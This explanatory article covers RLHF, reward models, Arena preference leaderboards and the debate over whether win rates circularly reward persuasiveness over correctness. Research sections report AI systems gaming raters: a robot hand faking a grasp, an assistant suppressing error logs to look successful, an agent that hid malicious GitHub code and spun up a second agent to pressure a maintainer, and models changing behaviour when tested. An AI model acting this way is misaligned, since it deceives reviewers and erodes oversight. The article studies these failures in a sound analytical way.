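# Human Preference Win Rates and the Problem of Circular Evaluation of AI Models

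## How preference votes both train and rank AI models

A preference win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer one AI model's answer to another's. Chatbot developers use these comparisons to train models and later to rank the finished models.

In a hypothetical comparison, a user asks two models whether 1,003 is a prime number. The first answers, "No, it is 17 × 59." The second says it is prime and gives a longer explanation under a heading. It notes that 1,003 is odd, that its digits add up to 4, so 3 does not divide it, that it does not end in 0 or 5, and that dividing it by 7, 11 or 13 leaves a remainder of 2. These checks are correct, but the model stops before trying 17. The user doesn't check the arithmetic, finds the longer answer more thorough, and votes for it. The vote counts as a win for the second model because the scoring uses only the user's preference,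 not whether the answer is correct.

### Training on comparisons

Raters, the people who make such comparisons, may be paid annotators, volunteers or experts in a subject. Developers ask them to compare answers mostly because comparing is easier than the alternatives. Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training with human feedback, that people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. If raters mark answers out of five instead, one may give a four where another gives a three. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave much the same reason in *Chatbot Arena* for using pairwise votes on a public website, where it would be hard to hold every visitor to one grading rubric.

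Developers collect preference votes in different ways. Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint for its early Claude models, so raters had to favor one answer. OpenAI has shown users two answers side by side within ChatGPT. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the result to one chosen and one rejected answer before training on it, whatever the scale.

Raters also work under very different instructions. OpenAI gave the annotators for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. Voters on Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models' answers, get much less guidance. Arena's *How It Works* advises them to "dig into the responses and decide which answer best fits your needs".

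People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers build a stand-in. This is the reward model, which they train on the collected comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The gap between two answers' numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater picks the first:

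P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, second) − r(x, first)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. That chance rises to 73% if the first answer scores 1 higher, and to 95% if it scores 3 higher.

To fit the reward model, a developer computes the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice in each recorded pair, then adjusts the parameters in small steps to raise that probability across the whole data set. The vote on 1,003 raises the longer answer's score relative to the shorter one's, but a single vote has very little effect. If most raters notice the error in cases like this one, the fitted scores should come to favour the shorter answer.

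According to Lambert, that one number compresses many things, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the design of the voting screen. The usual justification for a single number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that if someone's preferences obey a few axioms, a single utility function can represent them. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In Lambert's view, essentially none of the axioms hold for raters' comparisons, because preferences drift, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. A reward model may still predict votes well, but it is then an approximation, and developers have to measure how accurate it is.

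Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to change the chatbot. The chatbot produces answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a learning algorithm shifts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times, usually without anyone reading the answers. Since the reward model's training data covered only a limited range of answers, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. The quantity to maximise is then roughly

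r(x, y) − β × log(new probability of y / original probability of y)

where β sets the price of moving away. A small β permits larger changes for the sake of a higher score.

RLHF is only one part of training. In mathematics and programming, where software can often check a solution, developers also reward correct answers directly. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, but people also compare answers to questions that do have one, such as the question about 1,003.

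It helps to separate three quantities. *Correctness* is whether an answer is right, as determined by a check that does not depend on the rater. For example, 17 × 59 is 1,003 regardless of how people vote. *Approval* is a rater's judgement that an answer is good or correct, whether or not it is. *Predicted approval* is the reward model's estimate of that judgement, and RLHF directly raises this estimate. A win rate among real people measures approval, so it can show that a reward model has mispredicted what people like, but establishing correctness takes a separate check.

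### From votes to a leaderboard

Arena started in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, under a research group called LMSYS. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and changed its name to Arena in January 2026.

A visitor types in any question and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for one, call a tie or mark both as bad, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count toward the rankings. Most votes in the early data followed a single question and answer, since Chiang and colleagues found an average of 1.3 turns per conversation up to January 2024.

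Some votes now come from ordinary one-model chats. Arena began turning a tenth of these chats into comparisons in March 2026 and has counted the resulting votes since May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a correction for each bias.

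When two models have been compared many times, their win rate can be counted directly from the votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post on the site's ranking method, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. A model with 110 wins, 60 losses and 30 ties against another model has a win rate of 125 out of 200, or 62.5%.

Counting votes isn't enough to rank hundreds of models, because many pairs have had few direct comparisons. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard from Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Those models form 90,951 possible pairs, so an even spread would give each pair about 100 votes. The actual spread is far from even, partly because Arena retires old models before many of the new ones arrive.

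The standard remedy is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model gets one score, and the scores fix every win rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score B − score A))

Reward models use the same formula, but they score one answer to one prompt, while a leaderboard scores a whole model across whatever prompts voters submitted.

Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would pick that pair of models, so that pairs shown more often would not dominate the scores. Arena can also correct for the length and formatting of responses by including them in the fit, which it calls style control.

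The formula makes it possible to compare models that voters have never seen side by side, because odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at the same rate, then A should beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time.

Arena publishes its scores on the scale of Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use. At first it also calculated them in the chess manner, updating the ratings after every vote so that recent votes weighed more. That suits a chess player, whose strength changes over the years. A fixed version of a language model does not change, and LMSYS moved to the Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023, which ignores the order of the votes and gave steadier ratings. The units stayed the same:

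P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating B − rating A) / 400))

The divisor of 400 is a chess convention. The US Chess Federation already defined a "class" of players as 200 points wide. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), Arpad Elo chose 400 so that a player one class above an opponent would have close to a 75% chance of winning.

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons, with ties counting as half. To get this figure, we divide −100 by 400, which gives −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64.

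Gaps at the top of the leaderboard are much smaller than that. In Arena's November table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood first with 1,527 points. Its 7-point lead over the second model gives it a predicted win rate of 51% against that model, and its 34-point lead over the fifteenth gives it 55%. A model can rank first and still lose nearly half of its comparisons with close rivals. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model 222 points behind the leader, should beat it about 22% of the time. The order is also uncertain, and Arena now prints beside each rank the best and worst rank that the statistical error allows.

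The assumption that one score can describe each model is strong, and it fails in at least one systematic way. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. When two versions of one model were compared, the votes were more lopsided than the formula predicts. The gap between their scores has to grow by 37% to match the votes, which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. For example, a preview version of Yi-Large had a predicted win rate of 55% against the final version but won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

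They suggest that near-copies share most of their behavior, so a vote between them depends on the few details in which they differ, and the better version wins more consistently. The figure of 1.37 excludes ties, and it drops to 1.19 when ties count as half wins, as they do on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues also found that correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard. The correction probably matters more to a developer who wants to know how much better a new version is than the old one, since uncorrected scores tend to understate the difference.

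### What developers use the votes for

Arena has grown a great deal since its founders described it. Chiang and colleagues reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users as of January 2024. Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive, wrote in his letter *$100M in eight months* that by mid-2026 the platform had passed 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with more than 10 million visitors a month. Those totals include images, video and code as well as text, and Arena recently began measuring how AI agents behave.

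Developers also use the site to test models before release. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets a company enter several unreleased variants of a model, each under its own codename. A variant normally stays until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, though the company can withdraw it sooner. Arena then reports the result privately to the company. It also shares conversation data from these tests to help the company improve its models. The public leaderboard shows only models that are, or soon will be, publicly available.

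LMArena also sells detailed evaluations based on visitors' feedback to AI laboratories and other businesses. It suggested that software developers could use the same feedback to choose which model to build on. Angelopoulos wrote that within eight months of the paid service's launch, annualized revenue was more than $100 million.

How much the votes influence development is harder to establish from outside. In 2025 LMArena told its voters that their preferences had already "changed how models are trained, which ones get released", and what laboratories chose to improve next. LMArena sells evaluations, so it has an interest in saying this, and it added that some developers use the votes more than others. The testing policy is firmer evidence, at least of how votes and conversations reach the people who train the models.

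Critics call this arrangement circular because developers train models to win approval and then cite that approval as evidence that the models are good. If wrong answers can persuade people, a rising win rate may mean that models are becoming more persuasive rather than more correct.

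## The case that preference evaluation is circular

The worry about circularity is almost as old as training on human feedback. OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* gives an early example from training simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's judgements of their behaviour. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

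If OpenAI had checked the result by showing the same camera's footage to new people, those people would probably have approved of it too, since they would have had the same misleading view. A camera on the other side would have exposed the trick.

The case against preference win rates applies this reasoning to chatbots:

1. Training selects for approval. RLHF makes an answer more likely when a reward model predicts that raters will like it.
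2. Approval departs from correctness in systematic ways. Some kinds of wrong answer win approval more often than others.
3. The evaluation measures the same kind of approval, from people who judge answers in much the same way as those whose judgements shaped the training.
4. So the evaluation cannot reveal the errors that training has learned to exploit. A mistake that raters miss counts as a success both times.

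The first premise describes RLHF, so the argument depends mostly on the second. If raters made only random errors, at a rate that nothing in the answer could change, training could not exploit them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that the errors aren't random. People short of time rely on shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on their judgements inherits these weaknesses.

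The claim is that votes miss errors that raters cannot see, and that training on approval tends to favour those errors. This is narrower than the word "circular" suggests, because raters still catch many errors, and a model that gets worse in ways they can see will lose votes.

### What training and evaluation have in common

How far the third premise holds depends on what the two stages share. There are three possibilities, and they need different remedies.

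If the same annotators supply the training comparisons and grade the finished model, the model may have learned their personal tastes. Hiring new raters for the evaluation fixes this.

Developers may train on the same votes that rank their models, or use those votes to choose which version to release. New raters don't help if developers also get their votes. The evaluator has to withhold some votes from anyone who trains or selects models.

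Even if developers never see a new rater's vote, that rater may miss the same error that earlier raters missed, because it is hard to spot in a few minutes. Better secrecy or more raters of the same kind won't change that. Catching the error requires raters with more time, knowledge or tools, or a check that doesn't depend on raters.

This last overlap isn't automatic. As Wen and colleagues point out, a chatbot in training receives the reward model's scores, not the reactions of the people who will later judge it. Some tricks that earn high scores from a reward model look absurd to a person. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that scored highly on an automatic measure even though its text was barely readable. A win rate among real people would expose that failure, but it would miss tricks that work on both the reward model and people. Wen and colleagues found in their own experiments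 that such tricks can emerge from ordinary RLHF.

### Why approval alone cannot show what improved

A little arithmetic shows what an approval figure leaves out. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve, which is the false approval rate. Then

total approval = p × a + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Raters approve 80% of the right answers (40) and 40% of the wrong ones (20), so total approval is 60%. After further training, the model still gets 50 right and raters still approve 80% of those, but they now approve 65% of the wrong answers. Total approval rises to 72.5% with no gain in accuracy.

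Someone who sees only the rise from 60% to 72.5% can't tell that this is what happened. Other changes give exactly the same figure:

| What changed | Accuracy (p) | Right answers approved (a) | Wrong answers approved (f) | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong answers became more convincing | 50% | 80% | 65% | 72.5% |
| The model became more accurate | 81.25% | 80% | 40% | 72.5% |
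| All answers became more appealing | 50% | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy fell while wrong answers became more convincing | 40% | 80% | 67.5% | 72.5% |

Statisticians call this an identification problem because there is one equation and three unknowns. A million more votes would estimate the 72.5% more precisely but would not help to choose between the rows. That requires checking which answers are right, at least for a sample.

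The formula also shows how the incentive shifts during training. One extra percentage point of accuracy adds a − f points of approval. At the starting point, this is 0.4 points, while raising the false approval rate by one point adds 0.5. Once f reaches 65%, a point of accuracy adds only 0.15. If raters approved wrong answers as often as right ones, training on approval would not reward accuracy at all.

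The false approval rate can also rise when a model improves. Of the 50 wrong answers at the start, raters caught 30 and missed 20. Suppose training corrects half of the ones they caught and changes nothing else. The model now gets 65 questions right, and raters miss 20 of its 35 remaining errors. No answer has become more misleading, but the false approval rate has risen from 40% to 57% because training corrected only errors that raters had caught. If raters approve 80% of the right answers as before, total approval is 72%, almost the same as in the table. Users would be better off with this model, although they would have more reason to doubt their ability to tell when it is wrong.

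Pairwise votes have the same problem. Take models A and B, each right on half of the questions, independently of each other. Suppose raters choose the right answer 70% of the time when only one is right, and otherwise split evenly. Each model then wins half of the comparisons. Now make B's wrong answers more convincing, so that they win 50% of the time against A's right answers and 70% of the time against A's wrong ones. The four possible cases (only B right, only A right, both wrong, both right) are equally common, so B's win rate is

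¼ × 0.7 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.7 + ¼ × 0.5 = 0.6

B now wins 60% of the time but is no more accurate than A. To reach 60% through accuracy alone, with raters behaving as they did at first, B would have had to answer every question correctly. On Arena's scale, a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points, roughly twice the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. A Bradley–Terry fit can't distinguish between the two explanations either, because it uses the same votes.

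### Why circularity is worse than bias

All measurements have some bias, and often it does little harm. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high still shows which of two people is heavier. Similarly, raters' preference for confident prose need not distort a ranking if all the models write equally confidently.

Suppose one model is right 50% of the time and another 60%, and that raters approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones from both. Their approval rates are 60% and 64%, so the more accurate model ranks first. If raters instead approve 65% of wrong answers from both, the rates are 72.5% and 74%, so the gap is smaller but the order is still correct.

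The bias becomes a problem when it differs between models. If the developer of the less accurate model trains harder on approval and raises its false approval rate to 65%, while the other model's rate stays at 40%, the less accurate model leads by 72.5% to 64%.

Optimising models for human approval tends to make rater bias benefit some models more than others. If raters favour a certain kind of wrong answer, models that produce more of those answers win more often, and the developer who optimises hardest for approval gains the most. If every developer optimised equally hard, the ranking might survive, but steadily rising approval would still give a false picture of progress. Critics therefore regard circularity as more serious than bias, because an evaluator can measure a fixed bias once and subtract it, but has to keep measuring one that training enlarges.

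### Goodhart's law and over-optimised reward models

The general principle is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and the idea to earlier writers, including Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

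Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how quickly a reward model stops being a good guide. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised chatbots against these imperfect copies, and tracked both the copies' scores and the gold scores.

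At first the two rose together. Beyond a certain point the copy's score kept rising while the gold score fell. In one method, called best-of-n, the chatbot writes n answers and the copy picks its favourite. There the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's original behaviour, α reflects the early gain and β the damage from going too far. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with a logarithm in the formula.

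Gao and colleagues considered four explanations for the fall, taken from a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Answer length illustrates two of them. Longer answers may be better within the range that the reward model was trained on, but not far beyond it. This is called extremal Goodhart, and Gao's group expected it to account for most of the fall. In causal Goodhart, length may go along with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer doesn't improve it.

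Simple noise has a milder effect, called regressional Goodhart. If a score is the true value plus an independent error, selecting for high scores partly selects for errors that raise the score. If the true value and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. But the true value still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in true value. The last possibility is that a model manipulates the measure, which is called adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

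Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the damage. The penalty for moving away from the original behaviour acted much like stopping the training early and did not produce a better chatbot at any given distance from that behaviour, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that this could depend on the training settings.

Researchers have since found the same pattern in some newer methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation.

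The amount of preference data also sets a limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took 1,000 opening prompts from an Arena data set, generated 600 answers to each, and had a 70-billion-parameter reward model judge up to 300,000 pairs. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the developer lets the chatbot move from its original behaviour. Taken at face value, the formula implies that doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion, with four times as much movement. A developer who allows more movement than the data can support risks optimising for the reward model's mistakes.

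These results support the critics less directly than they may seem to, because they concern the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. Real voters can detect that gap, and in the 2024 experiments a preference win rate showed the decline. The circularity argument depends on a different gap, between what raters approve and what is correct. Gao and colleagues named this second gap as the main limitation of their work and gave the robot hand as an example.

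The distinction also affects which remedies work. Developers can collect fresh comparisons during training and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds adds a benefit proportional to log k. But fresh comparisons only help the reward model predict what raters currently prefer. If raters consistently miss some kind of error, a reward model that predicts their preferences more accurately will miss it too.

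### When raters see only part of the work

The gap between approval and correctness is easiest to analyse when raters can't see everything a model did. Raters are increasingly in this position, because chatbots now search the web, run programs and edit files, and users often see only the final report.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example in which an assistant installs software and a rater reads the log. The assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. If the CUDA installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the assistant has added a command that discards errors. With that command, the log of a failed installation contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the assistant had never tried to install it.

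A rater who reads that log has to guess what happened. If the rater thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, the clean log looks better than one with an error, and training on the rater's choices teaches the assistant to discard errors. If the rater is suspicious enough, that incentive disappears. In a small simulation, the assistant changed its behaviour at exactly the level of suspicion that Lang and colleagues had calculated.

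Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the model's work looks better to raters than the best possible behaviour would, and that raters overestimate it more. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which a model does worse work to prove to raters that it did the work. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the rater suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the step, the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not have. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

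Their first main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same log. In these cases, if the behaviour that looks best to raters is not actually the best, a model fully optimised by RLHF must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The trained model maximises how good its work looks to someone reading the log, so new raters with the same log and the same beliefs would, on average, rate its work above that of a model whose behaviour is actually best. In this setting, circularity is a mathematical result. To avoid it, some raters need to see the full record.

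A second theorem shows that a developer who knows exactly how raters interpret what they see, and who collects unlimited comparisons, may still be unable to work out what the raters want. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors, so the raters' choices reveal only an average of how much they value the two outcomes. This resembles the approval formula, in which votes determine a total but not the amounts that make it up.

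These results come from simplified raters in very small simulated tasks. Lang and colleagues also assume that people choose more reliably the larger the difference in value they expect, an assumption they consider optimistic. In the example with the long log, however, comparisons do contain enough information to recover what the rater wants. When Lang and colleagues adjusted training for the rater's limited view, the assistant chose the best action in three of four test settings, compared with none without the adjustment. Outside a simulation, a developer would have to find out what each rater believes about the parts they can't see, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

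### Christiano's warning about graded models

Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF at OpenAI, raised related concerns in the 2026 Hinton Lectures. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the host, Geoffrey Hinton, see RLHF as a temporary fix because it rewards models for high scores and not for helping people. Field writes that AI systems "are learning to game this grading process" as they become more complex. Hinton added that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals those people intended.

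Christiano's main example came from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Anthropic's Claude. An agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a task, and the project's maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid what it had done, then created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. This is strong evidence that a current model will manipulate a human reviewer when it needs the reviewer's consent. It is weaker evidence about preference votes, because the agent was trying to complete a task, not to get a good rating for its answer.

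In the last lecture, Christiano said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). If so, the behaviour that earns a good result in a test may not continue in ordinary use.

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview published a few days after the lectures. In it, Christiano says that better graders and fixes for gamed rewards should work for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. His concern extends to any score that a model can raise without doing what people wanted, including the result of an automatic test. Developers who replaced votes with tests would avoid the raters' blind spots but would then have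 to look for blind spots in the tests.

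## The case that preference votes are a sound measure

Many requests have no correct answer, though critics assume that each one does and that the voter may have missed it. Suppose someone asks for a birthday poem for a sister, reads two, and picks the less sentimental one. No later check could show that this vote was wrong, because the person wanted a poem they liked.

The circularity argument depends on a difference between what people approve of and what is correct. When a model writes poems, approval is the only thing to measure, so the argument doesn't apply. A developer can train a model to write poems that people like and then ask other people whether they like them. This is no more circular than a restaurant changing its menu after diners complain and then asking new diners what they think.

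Arena describes its purpose in similar terms. LMArena wrote in 2025 that it wanted its leaderboard to show "which AI models people genuinely prefer", and that each model "just has to be better, in the eyes of the community". Arena now tells visitors that the best evaluations reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion". LMArena also called it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, though critics worry about developers optimising for votes.

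There is a good argument for preference votes beyond matters of taste, because users know what they meant by a question, how much they already understand, and whether they wanted a paragraph or a page. An expert grading the same answer would have to guess. LMArena adds that its voters are unpaid and judge answers to their own questions, and that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so models can't memorise the test. These features deal with leaked test questions and bored annotators, but a motivated voter with a new question may still fail to notice that an answer is wrong.

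Users have the final say on taste and tone, but only partly on usefulness. A user can tell at once whether instructions for fixing a tap are easy to follow. Whether the instructions stop the leak doesn't depend on the user's opinion, and the user finds out later.

Most Arena votes involve facts of this kind. In July 2026, Arena published an audit of about 130,000 comparisons from its text leaderboard, in which software extracted claims that a web search could check. In 76% of the comparisons, at least one answer contained such a claim. Answers averaged five claims each, and Arena's system judged 87% of all claims true, leaving roughly two false claims for every three answers. A voter may still have good reasons to prefer the answer with more errors.

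Arena accepts that factual errors are hard for voters to catch, and now offers an optional ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%. It still defends votes for well-presented answers on the grounds that a chatbot has to communicate well, and says that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do".

LMArena has sometimes claimed more for its scores. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, its 2025 reply to critics of its testing policy, maintains that any non-trivial rise in a model's score "has to come from substantial model improvements". This is nearly true by definition if an improvement is whatever makes people prefer a model, but it needs evidence if improvement means more correct answers. LMArena argued, correctly, that new votes bring down scores that were high by luck, but those votes can't show that a model answers more questions correctly.

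### Why a win rate is a faithful summary of preferences

An evaluator who accepts the users' authority must still turn their choices into a score. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that any score meeting two conditions must be a form of win rate.

In their setup, an evaluator chooses a range of questions, a model to assess and an opponent, called the anchor. For each question and pair of answers, raters have some probability of preferring the model's answer. This probability depends on the raters, so the evaluator can't choose it.

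Zhang and Ranganath call the first condition preference-consistency. If the model always answers a given question with y and the anchor always answers it with y₀, the score must be higher when raters are more likely to prefer y to y₀.

The other condition, prevalence-consistency, concerns mixtures. If a model gives one kind of answer 60% of the time and another kind 40%, its score must be the average of the scores for the two kinds, weighted 60 to 40. The same rule applies to mixtures of questions and anchors.

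Only one family of scores meets both conditions:

score = average of h(P(y preferred to y₀))

The average covers the questions, the model's answers and the anchor's answers, each weighted by how often it occurs. The function h can be any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate.

The proof starts with a single question and a single pair of answers, where preference-consistency fixes the score apart from the choice of h. Every larger evaluation is a mixture of such cases, and prevalence-consistency requires its score to be a weighted average of their scores. For example, if 60% of a model's answers each have an 80% chance of beating the anchor's answer and the rest each have a 30% chance, the model's win rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%.

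This gives developers a reason to prefer win rates to some other measures. Developers sometimes check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer in stored pairs, but this check ignores how often the model would actually give either answer. Zhang and Ranganath describe a model that ranks two decent answers correctly but usually produces a third, which people strongly dislike. That model would pass the check but lose most of its comparisons.

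The theorem allows different versions of h, which can rank two models differently. Suppose model X has a 60% chance of beating the anchor on every question, while model Y has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 25% chance on the rest. X has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 57.5%. But if h converts each probability to log-odds, which gives extra weight to near-certain wins and losses, X scores 0.41 and Y scores 0.55. The evaluator also has to choose the questions, the anchor and the raters.

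More importantly for the dispute about circularity, the proof does not depend on whether answers are correct. If every rater chose the longer answer, the win rate would still be the right summary of their preferences, and it would measure length. If raters always chose the wrong answer when only one was right, the least accurate model would have the highest win rate. Accuracy would then fail preference-consistency, because it would give higher scores to answers that raters reject.

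Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to what an evaluator can conclude "based on preference data alone". Their theorem is a good reply to the objection that a win rate misrepresents the votes, but it doesn't address whether the votes track the truth, which only an experiment can settle.

### Comparing preference rankings with accuracy rankings

In the most direct experiment so far, *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) ranked models by pairwise comparisons on questions with known answers, then checked whether the order matched the models' accuracy.

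Remeli and Hardt used five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers and could differ in style, as they would in a chat. A model judge, a language model used in place of a person, then compared pairs of answers without seeing the solutions and chose the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these choices and separately marked the answers against the solutions.

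Their main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model that OpenAI has released for anyone to download. The table shows how many pairs of models its ranking put in the wrong order:

| Benchmark | Type of question | Models ranked | Pairs of models | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions from many subjects | 12 | 66 | 4 (6%) |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 27 | 351 | 26 (7.4%) |
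| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 13 | 78 | 6 (7.7%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level problems | 10 | 45 | 4 (8.9%) |
| SimpleQA | Factual questions | 11 | 55 | 11 (20%) |

A random ranking would get about half of the pairs wrong, so these are good results. They also remain good when the comparisons are harder. Remeli and Hardt had dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. When they put such models back into the GSM8K test, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose only to about 9%.

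SimpleQA is the most informative case because the judge could answer only 4.9% of its questions, fewer than any of the models it ranked. When Remeli and Hardt had the judge mark each answer on its own as right or wrong, the resulting ranking got 21 of the 55 pairs of models wrong (38.2%), compared with 20% for the ranking from pairwise comparisons.

Only some of the other judges showed this advantage. On SimpleQA, Microsoft's phi-4 put about 42% of pairs in the wrong order when it compared answers, only a little better than chance, and 74% when it marked them one at a time. Google's Gemma 3 27B got about 38% wrong by comparing and only 17% by marking. OpenAI's much stronger o3, which answered 59.3% of the questions correctly, got 9% wrong by comparing and 2% by marking. A judge with good knowledge of the subject may do better by marking answers directly, but an evaluator at the limits of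 current knowledge may not know which judges have it.

### How a weak judge can get the order right

It seems odd that a judge could rank models on questions that it can't answer. The simple model behind the earlier example of pairwise votes explains how this can happen. Let q be the judge's chance of picking the right answer when only one is right, with random choices otherwise. If model A is right on a share pA of questions and model B on a share pB, then

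A's win rate = ½ + (q − ½) × (pA − pB)

When both answers are right or both are wrong, voters choose at random, which favours neither model. On the remaining questions, A's advantage depends on the share that only A gets right minus the share that only B gets right, which always equals pA − pB. So the more accurate model wins more than half of the comparisons if q is even slightly above ½.

Suppose A is right 60% of the time and B 50%. A judge with q = 0.7 would give A a win rate of 52%, which would take about 2,500 comparisons to distinguish reliably from a tie. A judge with q = 0.55 would give A a win rate of only 50.5%, which would take about 40,000. A less knowledgeable judge needs more data but ranks the two models in the same order.

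Comparing two answers also cancels any strictness or leniency that applies equally to both, whereas marking them one at a time leaves it in the scores. On SimpleQA, phi-4 marked as incorrect about 77% of the responses in which a model declined to answer, although its instructions provided a separate label for them. This unfairly lowered the scores of models that admitted ignorance. Remeli and Hardt left such responses out of the pairwise test, so some of the advantage of comparing may come from that test's easier material.

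How much a judge's mistakes distort a ranking also depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all agreed with human choices 60% of the time but disagreed on different pairs. Mistakes on pairs of nearly equal quality did little harm, because those choices were close to coin-flips and the errors averaged out. Rankings became much worse when the same number of mistakes fell on pairs with a large difference in quality.

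Brocai and Becker found something similar with real judges. They had language models compare 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. When they swapped the order of two texts, a small version of Gemma 3 chose the same text 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. This result is less reassuring for the top of a leaderboard, where the models are close together and the order depends on the comparisons such a judge can't settle.

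### When both answers are right or both are wrong

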